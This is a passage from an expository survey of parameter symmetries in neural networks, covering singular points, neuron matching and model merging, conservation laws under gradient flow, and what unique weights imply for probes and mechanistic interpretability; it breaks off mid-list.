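If singular points attract training and correspond to smaller networks, this could explain why large networks often learn simple functions. The correspondence is easiest to see in linear networks. A linear network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and two outputs can compute every $2\times2$ matrix of rank at most 1 and no others. These matrices form a cone whose only singular point is its tip, the zero matrix. The network can compute the zero matrix without its hidden neuron.

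*Learning on a Razor's Edge* (2025) extends this to polynomial networks. Under a condition on the layer widths, functions that a smaller network can compute are singular points of the set of all functions the architecture can compute. It is unknown in general whether other singular points exist, but in a small network with a cubic activation there are no others. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) instead studies the weights where the matrix of derivatives loses rank. For activations $t^r$ with large enough $r$, this happens exactly when some neurons are inactive or redundant.

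*Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (2025) describes a geometric sense in which singular points can favor certain functions. Suppose training finds the function in the set closest to the target. On the curve $(t^2,t^3)$, which has a sharp point at the origin, the origin is the closest point to every target in a whole region to its left, including $(-1,0.5)$. A point on a smooth part of the curve is the closest point only for targets along one line, so the sharp point is the best answer for many more targets.

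But the tip of the cone of rank-1 matrices is the closest point only to the zero matrix, since every other target has a better rank-1 approximation. *Do Neural Models Prefer Their Submodels?* (2026) reports similar differences in attention layers, where many singular sets of lower rank are not preferred solutions but a few exceptional ones are. A smaller network can therefore be singular without being the preferred solution. For polynomial networks, subnetworks are critical points of the loss for a wide range of targets, but those critical points may be saddles.

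For ReLU networks, *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (2026) studies which weights training can reach from a given start. In the idealized case of infinitely small steps, training preserves certain quantities set by the initial weights, so the weights must stay on a surface defined by these quantities. The singular points of this surface are again subnetworks, and once training reaches one, the neurons that have dropped out can never return. However, the surface has singular points only if the initial weights satisfy an exact equation. Random initial weights almost never do, so training rarely selects a smaller model in this way.

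## Parameter symmetries in training, comparing and merging networks

In their 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues call a group of symmetries complete if it connects any two points in the same fiber. Sussmann proved that reordering and sign flips form a complete group in this sense for minimal tanh networks with one hidden layer. If a type of network has hidden symmetries, its trivial symmetries are not complete.

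Completeness depends on which transformations count as symmetries. If every one-to-one transformation of the parameters that preserves the function counts, the symmetry group is complete for any network, because it can swap any two parameter settings that give the same function and leave all others fixed. Completeness is therefore informative only for groups with an explicit description, such as reordering and rescaling.

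The survey also covers weaker symmetries, some of which preserve only the loss. In one form of self-supervised training, for example, the loss depends on the outputs for two inputs only through their dot product. Rotating all outputs then changes the function but not the loss. The outputs $(3,4)$ and $(1,0)$ have dot product 3, and a quarter turn takes them to $(-4,3)$ and $(0,1)$, which also have dot product 3.

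Other symmetries preserve an average over the data distribution or the outputs on one batch. In the earlier example with 500 training inputs, at least 701 independent directions preserve the training outputs, but where the functional dimension is highest, only the 100 rescalings preserve the whole function.

### Matching neurons before averaging

Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. For example, averaging the earlier network $f(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)+4$ with a copy whose two neurons are swapped gives both neurons an incoming weight of 2, a bias of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. The result is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+0.5)+4$, which outputs 6.5 at $x=1$, while both originals output 5.

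The usual measure of such failures is the loss barrier between two settings of the weights,

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big(L\big(\lambda\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\theta_B\big)-\lambda L(\theta_A)-(1-\lambda)L(\theta_B)\Big).$$

The loss barrier between two networks is the largest amount by which the loss along the straight line between their weights exceeds the linear interpolation of their two losses. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

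In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that barriers between trained networks come from the order of the neurons. *REPAIR* (2022) states the conjecture as follows: if sufficiently wide networks are trained on the same task with stochastic gradient descent, then with high probability each network's neurons can be reordered so that no barriers remain between the networks. Each reordering depends on that network alone, so the conjecture is stronger than the claim that any two networks can be matched.

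Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, tested the conjecture on pairs of networks. Their fastest method, weight matching, reorders the neurons of network B to bring its weights as close as possible to those of network A. Since reordering does not change the size of any weight, the closest order is the one with the largest dot product between the two networks' weights. For the two copies of $f$, the hidden neurons' weights and biases have a dot product of −2 in the original order and 20 after a swap.

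With one hidden layer, standard algorithms find the best order quickly. With more, the best order in one layer depends on the order in its neighbors, and Ainsworth and colleagues proved that even approximating the optimum to within a constant factor is NP-hard. They therefore improve one layer at a time:

1. Pick a hidden layer and hold the order of all other layers fixed.
2. For each neuron in A and each neuron in B, compute the dot product of their incoming weights and add that of their outgoing weights.
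3. Pair the neurons so that the total is as large as possible.
4. Repeat with other layers until the order stops changing.

This typically takes seconds to minutes and needs no data. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried matching neurons by their outputs on training data and learning the neurons' order by training the averaged network.

All three methods removed the barrier on MNIST, and weight matching removed it for very wide residual networks on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, matching lowered the barrier by 67%. A barrier also remained between networks of ordinary width.

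These failures do not refute the conjecture, because it concerns wide networks and a failed search does not show that no suitable order exists. A network with three hidden layers of width 512 has about $10^{3498}$ orders, too many to check them all. Matching can also miss good orders early in training. Ainsworth and colleagues failed to find good matches there, but *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports that an order matched at the end of training connects the earlier checkpoints too.

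Whether reordering hidden units can connect two solutions by a low-loss line depends on training as well as architecture. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed good network weights that ordinary training would not find, and no reordering connects them to another solution by such a line.

The theory is clearer for linear networks. If all weight matrices are square and invertible, the zero-loss solutions form separate pieces, because a continuous path of invertible matrices cannot go from a positive determinant to a negative one. Swapping two neurons changes the sign of the determinant. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses this to prove that, after a suitable reordering of neurons, a path of zero loss connects any two solutions, though the path may be curved.

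Averaging two networks can hurt performance even when their neurons are well matched. *REPAIR* found that in an averaged network, the outputs of hidden neurons vary less across inputs as depth increases, until neurons in deep layers are nearly constant. If two matched neurons each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.4, their average has variance 0.7, and later layers lose more variance. Rescaling the neurons after averaging reduces the problem.

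### Wide networks that merge without matching

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) found that very wide networks can be averaged without any matching, although a common explanation for the role of width had been that wider networks have more neuron orders to choose from. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, plain averaging lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 5.1 after weight matching. For VGG-11 at 16 times its normal width, the drops were 1.3 and 7.0 points. These figures are averages over three merges, and the results varied considerably. On MNIST, matching did slightly better than plain averaging.

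The averaged network behaves like an ensemble, a combination of the two networks' outputs. Ito and colleagues found that at layer $\ell$ its output is close to

$$\frac{1}{2^\ell}\big(a^{(\ell)}_A+a^{(\ell)}_B\big).$$

To see how this can happen, suppose that the formula holds at one layer. Averaging the next weight matrices gives

$$\tfrac12(W_A+W_B)\cdot\tfrac1{2^\ell}(a_A+a_B)=\tfrac1{2^{\ell+1}}\big(W_Aa_A+W_Ba_B+W_Aa_B+W_Ba_A\big).$$

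If each network's weights map the other's activations nearly to zero, the last two terms become negligible. The two computations then run side by side, provided ReLU also acts almost additively on their sum. Wide networks trained with weight decay can meet both conditions because their weight matrices have low effective rank. When Ito and colleagues weakened the weight decay, the effect disappeared.

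Shrinking all outputs by the same factor does not change which class scores highest, but it makes the predictions less confident. Ito and colleagues therefore rescaled the final scores before measuring the loss, and the barrier fell almost to zero. Their result means that a low barrier between very wide networks isn't evidence that the networks contain the same neurons. The experiments used small image datasets and extreme widths, so they don't show that matching is unnecessary for ordinary models.

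### Merging transformers

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network usually merge well, as *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, but averaging independently trained models typically ruins performance. If those models are transformers, reordering units to align them before averaging is often not enough, because attention and the residual stream also have continuous symmetries.

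For example, consider an attention head whose query and key weights are single numbers. If these weights are 2 and 3 in one model and −2 and −3 in another, their product is 6 in both. Averaging the two models' weights makes both the query and key weights zero, so their product is 0 instead of 6. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* therefore matches heads by their products $QK^{\mathsf T}$ and $OV^{\mathsf T}$. It also reorders the feedforward neurons and rotates the residual stream of one model.

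Weight matching provides a starting point for the reorderings and the rotation. Training then adjusts them to lower the loss of models near the midpoint between the two original models, without changing the functions those two compute. The table gives the remaining loss barriers for small image transformers and small language models with the GPT-2 architecture.

| Method | Image models, CIFAR-10 | Language models |
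|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Matching by activations | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows differ only in how they align the residual stream, so the gain comes from the rotation. A barrier of 0.41 is still substantial for a language model. It means the merged model assigns the correct next token about a third less probability, in geometric mean, than the originals do.

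*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) transforms both models instead of one. It reports barriers near zero for language models with 160 million parameters and small barriers for models with more than a billion. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) avoids choosing $Q$ and $K$ by merging their products and then splitting the result into two matrices. The average of two products can have twice the rank that a head allows, so the split may have to discard part of it.

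Larger symmetry groups aren't always necessary. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) found that reordering was enough for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks.

### Networks built without symmetries

One can build networks with few symmetries instead of matching them after training. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) tried two such designs in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*.

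One design fixes some of each neuron's incoming weights at random values and trains the rest. Each neuron in a layer has a different pattern of fixed weights, so swapping two neurons would move fixed values to places where they don't belong. The other design replaces the activation with

$$\sigma(z)=\eta(Fz)\odot z,$$

where $\eta$ is the sigmoid, $F$ is a fixed random matrix and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Because $F$ mixes the neurons, reordering them no longer commutes with the activation.

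The table gives the barrier at the midpoint between two independently trained networks. For the new designs, the two networks share the same fixed numbers and are averaged without any matching.

| Network | Standard | Standard, matched | New activation | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| ResNet, 8 times as wide | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |
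| Graph network, citation data | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

Fixed weights lowered the barrier more than matching did, but this result does not isolate the effect of symmetry. The fixed weights are much larger than typical trained ones, with a standard deviation of about 1 compared with 0.03 in one example, and sharing them may by itself lead two networks to learn similar neurons in similar places. The new activation provably has no reordering or rescaling symmetry, yet high barriers remain, so removing exact symmetries is not enough to eliminate them. A reordered network may still compute nearly the same function, just as sign flips have almost no effect when the activation is very close to tanh.

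Fixed weights also made the path from the initial to the trained weights smoother. Lim and colleagues trained 300 residual networks of each kind and measured the loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the trained ones. The loss fell or stayed level along the whole line for every network with fixed weights, but for only 26.3% of the standard networks. However, networks with fixed weights can take longer to train, and the weights of two trained copies are often about as far apart as those of two standard networks.

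For Bayesian neural networks, the posterior over the weights has at least one peak for each symmetric copy of a solution. A common approximation fits a single Gaussian to this posterior. Missing the other copies does no harm by itself, because all copies make the same predictions, but a Gaussian spread over several copies also covers averages of mismatched networks.

With this approximation, 16-layer fully connected networks reached only 13.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%. With fixed weights they reached 55.2%. Fixing weights made little difference where standard networks already trained well. Accuracy rose from 56.4% to 57.1% for eight layers and stayed at 82% for ResNet-20. The large gain at 16 layers may therefore come from making a very deep network trainable, not from better coverage of the posterior.

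Other Bayesian methods keep the standard architecture and remove symmetries afterwards. Zhao and colleagues describe methods that map each sampled network to a representative shared by all its symmetric copies, so that samples with different weights compute different functions.

### What rescaling conserves during training

Points in the same fiber have the same loss, but training can move them at different speeds. For $f(x)=w_1w_2x$, the squared size of the gradient is proportional to $w_1^2+w_2^2$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ give the same function, but a small training step changes the slope about 50 times as much at $(10,0.1)$ as at $(1,1)$. Some methods in the survey exploit this by moving the weights within the fiber to a point with a larger gradient. Others rescale neurons to keep the weights small, or change the training rule so that rescaling has no effect.

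Rescaling also gives a quantity that stays constant during training. Let $u$ contain a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias, and let $a$ contain its outgoing weights. The loss $L(\lambda u,a/\lambda)$ is the same for every positive $\lambda$, so its derivative at $\lambda=1$ is zero:

$$u\cdot\nabla_uL-a\cdot\nabla_aL=0.$$

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so $\dot u=-\nabla_uL$ and $\dot a=-\nabla_aL$. Therefore

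$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\|u\|^2-\|a\|^2\big)=2u\cdot\dot u-2a\cdot\dot a=-2\big(u\cdot\nabla_uL-a\cdot\nabla_aL\big)=0.$$

For the neuron $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-1)$, the conserved quantity is $9+1-4=6$. For its rescaled copy $0.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(30x-10)$, it is 999.96. If $u$ and $a$ are nonzero, each real value of this quantity corresponds to exactly one $\lambda>0$. Under gradient flow, the function and the starting weights together therefore determine $\lambda$, which the function alone does not.

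Actual training conserves this quantity only approximately. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes it by $\eta^2(\|\nabla_uL\|^2-\|\nabla_aL\|^2)$. Weight decay shrinks it exponentially toward zero, which balances the incoming and outgoing weights.

### More symmetries than conservation laws

In physics, Noether's theorem gives a conserved quantity for each continuous symmetry of a large class of systems. Nguyen and Montúfar proved in September 2026 that the relationship is reversed for gradient flow, where independent conserved quantities always give independent symmetries, but some symmetries have no conserved quantity of their own.

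A quantity $h$ stays constant for every dataset exactly when its gradient is perpendicular to every loss gradient. Moving the weights along the gradient of $h$ then leaves the loss unchanged, so these moves are a symmetry, at least over short distances. Conversely, every continuous symmetry assigns each point in parameter space a direction perpendicular to the loss gradients, but these directions need not be the gradient of any function.

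Nguyen and Montúfar illustrate this with the linear network $UV^{\mathsf T}x$, where $U$ and $V$ are $2\times2$ matrices. Mixing its two hidden neurons gives four independent symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities, the distinct entries of the symmetric matrix $U^{\mathsf T}U-V^{\mathsf T}V$. Rotations account for the difference. A rotation moves the weights around a circle, so a corresponding conserved quantity would need a gradient that always points along the circle. No such function exists, because it would increase all the way round and still have to return to its starting value.

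In general, the number of independent conserved quantities depends on the directions in which training can move the weights. The loss gradients of this network span four of the eight directions in parameter space, which leaves four for symmetries. Training can also move the weights in a fifth direction by alternating between datasets, much as a driver shifts a car sideways by going back and forth while turning the wheel. A conserved quantity must stay constant in that direction too, so there are only three.

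Near generic weights, the complete set of conserved quantities for one attention head consists of the distinct entries of $Q^{\mathsf T}Q-K^{\mathsf T}K$ and $V^{\mathsf T}V-O^{\mathsf T}O$. A head of size 64 has 4,160 of these quantities but 8,192 independent symmetries. The starting values of the conserved quantities therefore do not fully determine which equivalent weights training reaches.

Finitely identifiable polynomial networks have no such gap near generic weights. With the activation $t^r$, the only conserved quantities are $\|u\|^2-r\|a\|^2$, one for each hidden neuron. These theorems assume smooth activations, so they exclude ReLU. When Nguyen and Montúfar trained a language model with ordinary step sizes, some of the attention quantities drifted during long runs.

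Reordering neurons is a discrete symmetry, so it gives no conserved quantity, but it can still constrain training. If two neurons have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical gradients, so gradient descent never separates them. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* that sudden improvements in training occur when the weights leave such symmetric states. In a small network whose neurons started nearly identical, the loss fell fastest around the times when pairs of neurons moved apart. This timing fits the proposal but doesn't show that separation explains sudden improvements in large models.

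### Searching for unknown symmetries

Researchers have derived most known symmetries by hand, one architecture at a time. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) automates the search and includes symmetries that preserve a network's outputs only on given inputs.

A simple case shows how such a symmetry works. With the sigmoid $\sigma$, take

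$$f(x)=4\,\sigma(x\ln3)+3\,\sigma(0\cdot x).$$

At $x=1$, the output is $f(1)=4\cdot0.75+3\cdot0.5=4.5$. Changing the second neuron's incoming weight from 0 to $-\ln3$ lowers its contribution from 1.5 to 0.75. Raising the first neuron's outgoing weight from 4 to 5 adds 0.75 back, so $f(1)$ is still 4.5. But at $x=-1$ the output changes from 2.5 to 3.5.

When one neuron changes, $k$ others must compensate to preserve the outputs on $k$ inputs. Their new outgoing weights can be found by solving linear equations if the matrix of their outputs on those inputs is invertible. Zhao and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, a whole class of smooth transformations that preserve the outputs can be broken into steps that each involve at most $k+1$ hidden neurons, so the search can work on small parts of a large network.

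The method trains a separate neural network that takes the current weights and the size of a move, and returns new weights. The training objective rewards four properties:

- Infinitely small moves do not change the outputs on the chosen inputs.
- Two moves in a row have the same effect as the corresponding single move.
- The moves have a specified average size, so the method cannot succeed by leaving the weights alone.
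- If the method learns several symmetries, they move the weights in different directions.

Zhao and colleagues proved that small violations of the conditions on infinitely small moves produce only small errors over longer moves. In tests on small linear and ReLU networks, the method approximately recovered individual known symmetries. A simpler solver recovered whole groups of up to eight dimensions without being given the dimension.

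In a two-layer sigmoid network, the method learned the kind of compensation described above without being given the formula. It changed the selected weights by a median of 12%, and the changes in the two neurons' contributions nearly cancelled. Training on infinitely small moves reduced the mismatch between two successive moves and the equivalent single move from 0.306% to 0.037% of the distance moved.

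Zhao and colleagues then applied the method to Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They changed one feedforward neuron and adjusted others to preserve the model's outputs on one 16-token text. The selected weights changed by a median of only 0.069%, but a random change of similar size altered the output scores about 129 times as much as this combined change did. Changing the first neuron without adjusting the others altered the scores 49 times as much.

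These weight changes in Pythia-1B preserve the outputs only on the chosen text, so they generally change the network's function. They show how much the weights can vary without changing the outputs on a short text, but not whether transformers have symmetries beyond the known ones.

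## What unique weights do and do not give to interpretability

If a function determines a network's weights up to the trivial symmetries, it also determines what each hidden neuron computes. Two tanh networks that meet the uniqueness conditions and compute the same function have the same hidden activations at every input, apart from order and sign. If two ReLU networks with identifiable parameters compute the same function, each neuron's activations in one are a positive multiple of those of its partner in the other. The function therefore determines, for example, how many neurons in a layer are active at a given input.

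We can therefore draw some conclusions about hidden layers from behavior alone, and symmetry gives the clearest ones.

### Symmetric functions and symmetric layers

Swapping the two inputs of

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\tanh(2x_1+x_2)+\tanh(x_1+2x_2)$$

leaves the output unchanged, because each neuron turns into the other. Every tanh network with one hidden layer, no redundant neurons and this symmetry works in a similar way. Exchanging the two columns of its first weight matrix gives new weights that compute $f(x_2,x_1)$, which is the same function. By Sussmann's theorem, reordering and sign flips turn the old weights into the new ones. Each neuron therefore has a partner whose two incoming weights are exchanged, up to sign, or is its own partner. If the number of neurons is odd, at least one is its own partner, and it must have equal weights on both inputs. (The alternative is a neuron $\tanh(cx_1-cx_2)$,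 but the swap would change the sign of its contribution.)

More generally, a function is equivariant if transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the output. For example, rotating a photograph and then outlining the objects in it should give the same result as outlining them first and then rotating. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* proves that if a deep network with identifiable weights is equivariant, so is each of its layers. The proof has four steps:

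1. Take a transformation $g$, such as mirroring. Change the first layer's weights so that the layer applies $g$ to the input, and change the last layer's weights so that the layer undoes $g$ on the output. Since the function is equivariant, the new weights compute the same function.
2. By identifiability, exactly one trivial symmetry turns the old weights into the new ones. It consists of a reordering and rescaling $k_\ell$ for each hidden layer $\ell$.
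3. The layers in between still have their old weights. For each of them, applying $k_{\ell-1}$ to the layer's input must therefore have the same effect as applying $k_\ell$ to its output. In the first layer, $g$ takes the place of $k_0$.
4. Because each $k_\ell$ is unique, applying two transformations in a row to the input gives the product of their $k_\ell$'s. If mirroring twice restores the image, it also restores every hidden layer.

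An equivariant network of this kind must consist of equivariant layers. The theorem doesn't determine which neurons correspond to which or show how training produces such weights.

Generic identifiability is not enough here, because the weights that compute symmetric functions could all lie in the excluded set of measure zero. The proof therefore allows weights that come from a smaller network, provided they are identifiable within it. Leftover weights on unused neurons still have to be set to zero. For instance, $-2\sigma(x_1+x_2)$ is symmetric in its inputs, but a network that computes it may also contain a neuron $\sigma(2x_1+3x_2)$ with an outgoing weight of zero, which makes the hidden layer asymmetric. Setting the 2 and the 3 to zero restores the symmetry without changing the function.

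Hidden symmetries cause more trouble. The ReLU network

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)-1=x$$

computes an odd function, since changing the sign of the input changes the sign of the output. But replacing $x$ with $-x$ turns its neurons into $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, and no reordering or rescaling of the original neurons gives these. GELU also satisfies the identity $\sigma(x)-\sigma(-x)=x$ behind this example.

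*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* compares small autoencoders, which reproduce their input, with small classifiers, all trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Training used mirrored copies of the images and, in its second half, a penalty on outputs that did not respect mirroring. Although training did not reward symmetry in individual layers, the first layer in the tanh networks consisted largely of neurons that, up to sign, had symmetric weights or a partner with mirrored weights.

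The table shows how accurately a linear map can predict the effect of mirroring from the activations for the original image. The numbers are median errors relative to the size of the activations.

| Part of the network | Autoencoder, tanh | Autoencoder, GELU | Classifier, tanh | Classifier, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.029 | 0.40 | 0.077 | 0.19 |
| First layer and next weight matrix | 0.022 | 0.11 | 0.054 | 0.064 |

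The GELU networks look much more symmetric after the next weight matrix because that matrix can subtract one neuron of a pair from the other, and $\sigma(x) - \sigma(-x) = x$.

### Equal functions with different hidden representations

In a linear network, the invertible mixing that the function leaves free can change the hidden layer beyond recognition. Suppose a network with two inputs and two outputs has to return its input unchanged. One solution leaves the input as it is in both layers, so the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have perpendicular hidden vectors. Another solution is

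$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-10\\0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now the hidden vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$, less than six degrees apart, although the outputs are the same as before.

This matters for representational similarity analysis, a common way to compare networks with one another or with brains. The method takes the dot product between the hidden vectors of every pair of inputs, collects these in a similarity matrix, and correlates the matrices of two systems. In the example, the dot product between the two inputs' hidden vectors is 0 in one network and 1 in the other.

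Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, described all the weights that let a linear network with one hidden layer fit its training data as well as possible. They then identified which of these weights also minimize a further quantity. In the table, $X$ contains the training inputs, and the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

| Solutions | Do the data determine the similarity matrix? |
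|---|---|
| All | No |
| Smallest $W_2W_1$ | No |
| Smallest total of $W_1X$ and $W_2$ | Yes |
| Smallest total of $W_1$ and $W_2$ | Yes |

In the first two rows, the hidden layer is almost arbitrary. Braun and colleagues arranged the hidden vectors of one network in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task. In the last two rows, the hidden layer can only be rotated or reflected, which preserves dot products. The two resulting similarity matrices still generally differ.

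Braun and colleagues tested how comparisons between networks change when the weights move at random among solutions that compute the same function. For the unconstrained solutions, the correlation between similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Another common measure is how well a linear map predicts one network's activations from the other's. Its value depended more on the kind of solution than on whether the functions matched. Unconstrained networks carry information irrelevant to the task, so their activations predict those of other networks well but are hard to predict from them.

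Why, then, do separately trained networks often have similar representations? Good performance on new data can't be the reason in these linear networks, since it depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. The same is true of robustness to noisy inputs. Noise in the weights is different. For the network $w_1w_2x$ with $w_1w_2=1$ and $x=1$, adding independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to both weights gives an average squared error of

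$$(w_1^2+w_2^2)\,\sigma^2+\sigma^4.$$

When the noise is small, the weights $(1,1)$ give an error of about $2\sigma^2$, and the weights $(10,0.1)$ about $100\sigma^2$. In larger linear networks, robustness to such noise selects the solutions in the third row of the table. Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure toward small or robust weights may explain the similar representations. If so, the similarity would depend on how the networks were trained as well as what they compute.

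Nonlinear networks have less freedom to change their weights without changing their function, but redundant neurons restore much of it. Adding enough neurons with zero outgoing weights can make a similarity matrix look unrelated to the task. Braun and colleagues made this change, and others that preserve the function, to ReLU networks that recognize handwritten digits.

For a minimal tanh network with one hidden layer, the function determines the similarity matrix, because reordering and sign flips leave dot products unchanged. For a ReLU network, unique weights are not enough to determine the matrix, because rescaling changes it. If two inputs have hidden vectors $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$, the cosine of the angle between them is 0.80. Multiplying the first neuron's activations by 10 raises the cosine to 0.99. Scaling every neuron to the same variance before the comparison removes this ambiguity.

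### What the outputs determine about the last hidden layer

A language model computes its output scores by multiplying a final hidden vector $h(x)$ of length $d$ by an output matrix $\Lambda$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, worked out what the scores determine about $h$.

Suppose a second model with final vectors $h_*$ of the same length and output matrix $\Lambda_*$ gives the same scores for every input, so that $\Lambda_*h_*(x)=\Lambda h(x)$. If $\Lambda_*$ has rank $d$, we can solve for

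$$h_*(x)=(\Lambda_*^{\mathsf T}\Lambda_*)^{-1}\Lambda_*^{\mathsf T}\Lambda\,h(x).$$

The final vectors of the two models are therefore related by a fixed matrix. This matrix is invertible if $\Lambda$ also has rank $d$ and the vectors $h(x)$ span the whole space. The rank conditions are plausible for language models, whose vocabularies are usually much larger than $d$. If the output layer has biases, the relation can also include a constant shift. As in a linear network, the matrix can still be any invertible matrix, so the outputs don't determine the vectors' individual coordinates or dot products.

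The result matters for probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on hidden activations to detect some property, such as whether a request is harmful. Every linear probe on one model's final layer has a linear counterpart on the other's that gives the same score for every input. A probe restricted to a few coordinates may not have such a counterpart, because a single coordinate in one model may be a mixture of all the coordinates in the other. Linear probes are the simplest useful example of a family that stays the same under every such change of coordinates. Lee and Kondor proved that, among families of continuous probes with finitely many free coefficients, the only nontrivial ones with this property are the polynomials up to some fixed degree.

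Setting $\Lambda_*=\Lambda$ in the formula shows that the final vector is a linear function of the scores, so a linear probe on the final layer can detect only what a linear function of the scores could already detect. The theorem does not guarantee this for earlier layers, where models with equal outputs may differ in other ways.

Real models never agree exactly, so Lee and Kondor also give an approximate version of the theorem, in which the error depends on how sensitive the output matrix is to small changes. They transferred safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labeled data for Mistral-7B. The exact theorem does not guarantee this empirical result, because the two models compute different functions.

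### One network, many explanations

So far the comparisons have been between networks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually start with one trained network whose weights they know exactly, and try to describe the algorithm it runs. Even if those weights are unique, the description may not be. Consider

$$f(x_1,x_2)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-\tfrac12).$$

On inputs of 0 and 1, the network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Its weights are unique up to reordering and rescaling, because flipping either neuron or both would leave a linear term.

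| Inputs equal to 1 | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

One explanation is that the first neuron computes OR, the second computes AND, and the output is "OR but not AND". Here we count the first neuron as on when its value is above 0.5 and the second when its value is above 1. If we instead set the thresholds at 1.5 and 0.25, the first neuron computes AND and the second computes OR. Both explanations fit every value in the table.

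An intervention can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose we run the network on $(0,0)$ but replace the first neuron's value with 2, its value on $(1,1)$. The output is 6, which we count as 1 because it is above one half. The first explanation correctly predicts 1, since OR is now on and AND is off. The second predicts 0, since AND is now on and OR is off. The first explanation also passes every other test of this type.

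Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one mechanistic explanation of a network passes the usual tests, including such interventions. They trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to search exhaustively, and they used two strategies to look for explanations.

The first strategy is to find a circuit, a part of the network that performs the task by itself, and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues deleted neurons and connections in every possible way, tested what was left, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they assigned logic gates to neurons layer by layer, in every way that fit the activations, as in the table above. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

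The second strategy starts with an algorithm and searches for neurons that implement it. Méloux and colleagues tested the matches with interchange interventions, which replace a neuron's value with its value from another run. For just two candidate algorithms, they found that 159 ways of assigning the algorithm's steps to neurons passed every test. So interventions did not settle this case, although they had settled the small example.

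These counts need some care. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. Some of the algorithms are also very similar. In another XOR network, four of 56 candidate formulas passed. Two of these were

$$\neg(A\wedge B)\wedge(A\vee B)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\neg\big((A\wedge B)\vee\neg(A\vee B)\big).$$

The two formulas are equivalent by De Morgan's law, and their steps mapped to the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed. Most people would call this one explanation. But even with the first formula alone, the explanation had more than one possible location, because either of two neurons could serve as the OR gate.

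As the width of the two hidden layers rose from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one assignment under the second strategy. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates.

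Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. In its last few layers, which have only three neurons each, they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the network's answers. Each of these, together with the intact earlier layers, forms a circuit for the whole network.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. If it correctly predicts what happens when we change an input or a neuron, it is no less useful because another explanation predicts this equally well. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions. The reply works as long as the explanations agree on the cases of interest. In the small example, the two explanations agree on all four inputs but disagree about an intervention,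 so someone who plans to edit the network needs to know which is right.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) develops the practical view further. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis detected responses to social situations in the brain of a dead salmon. In the same way, many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate:

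- State which questions the explanation should answer.
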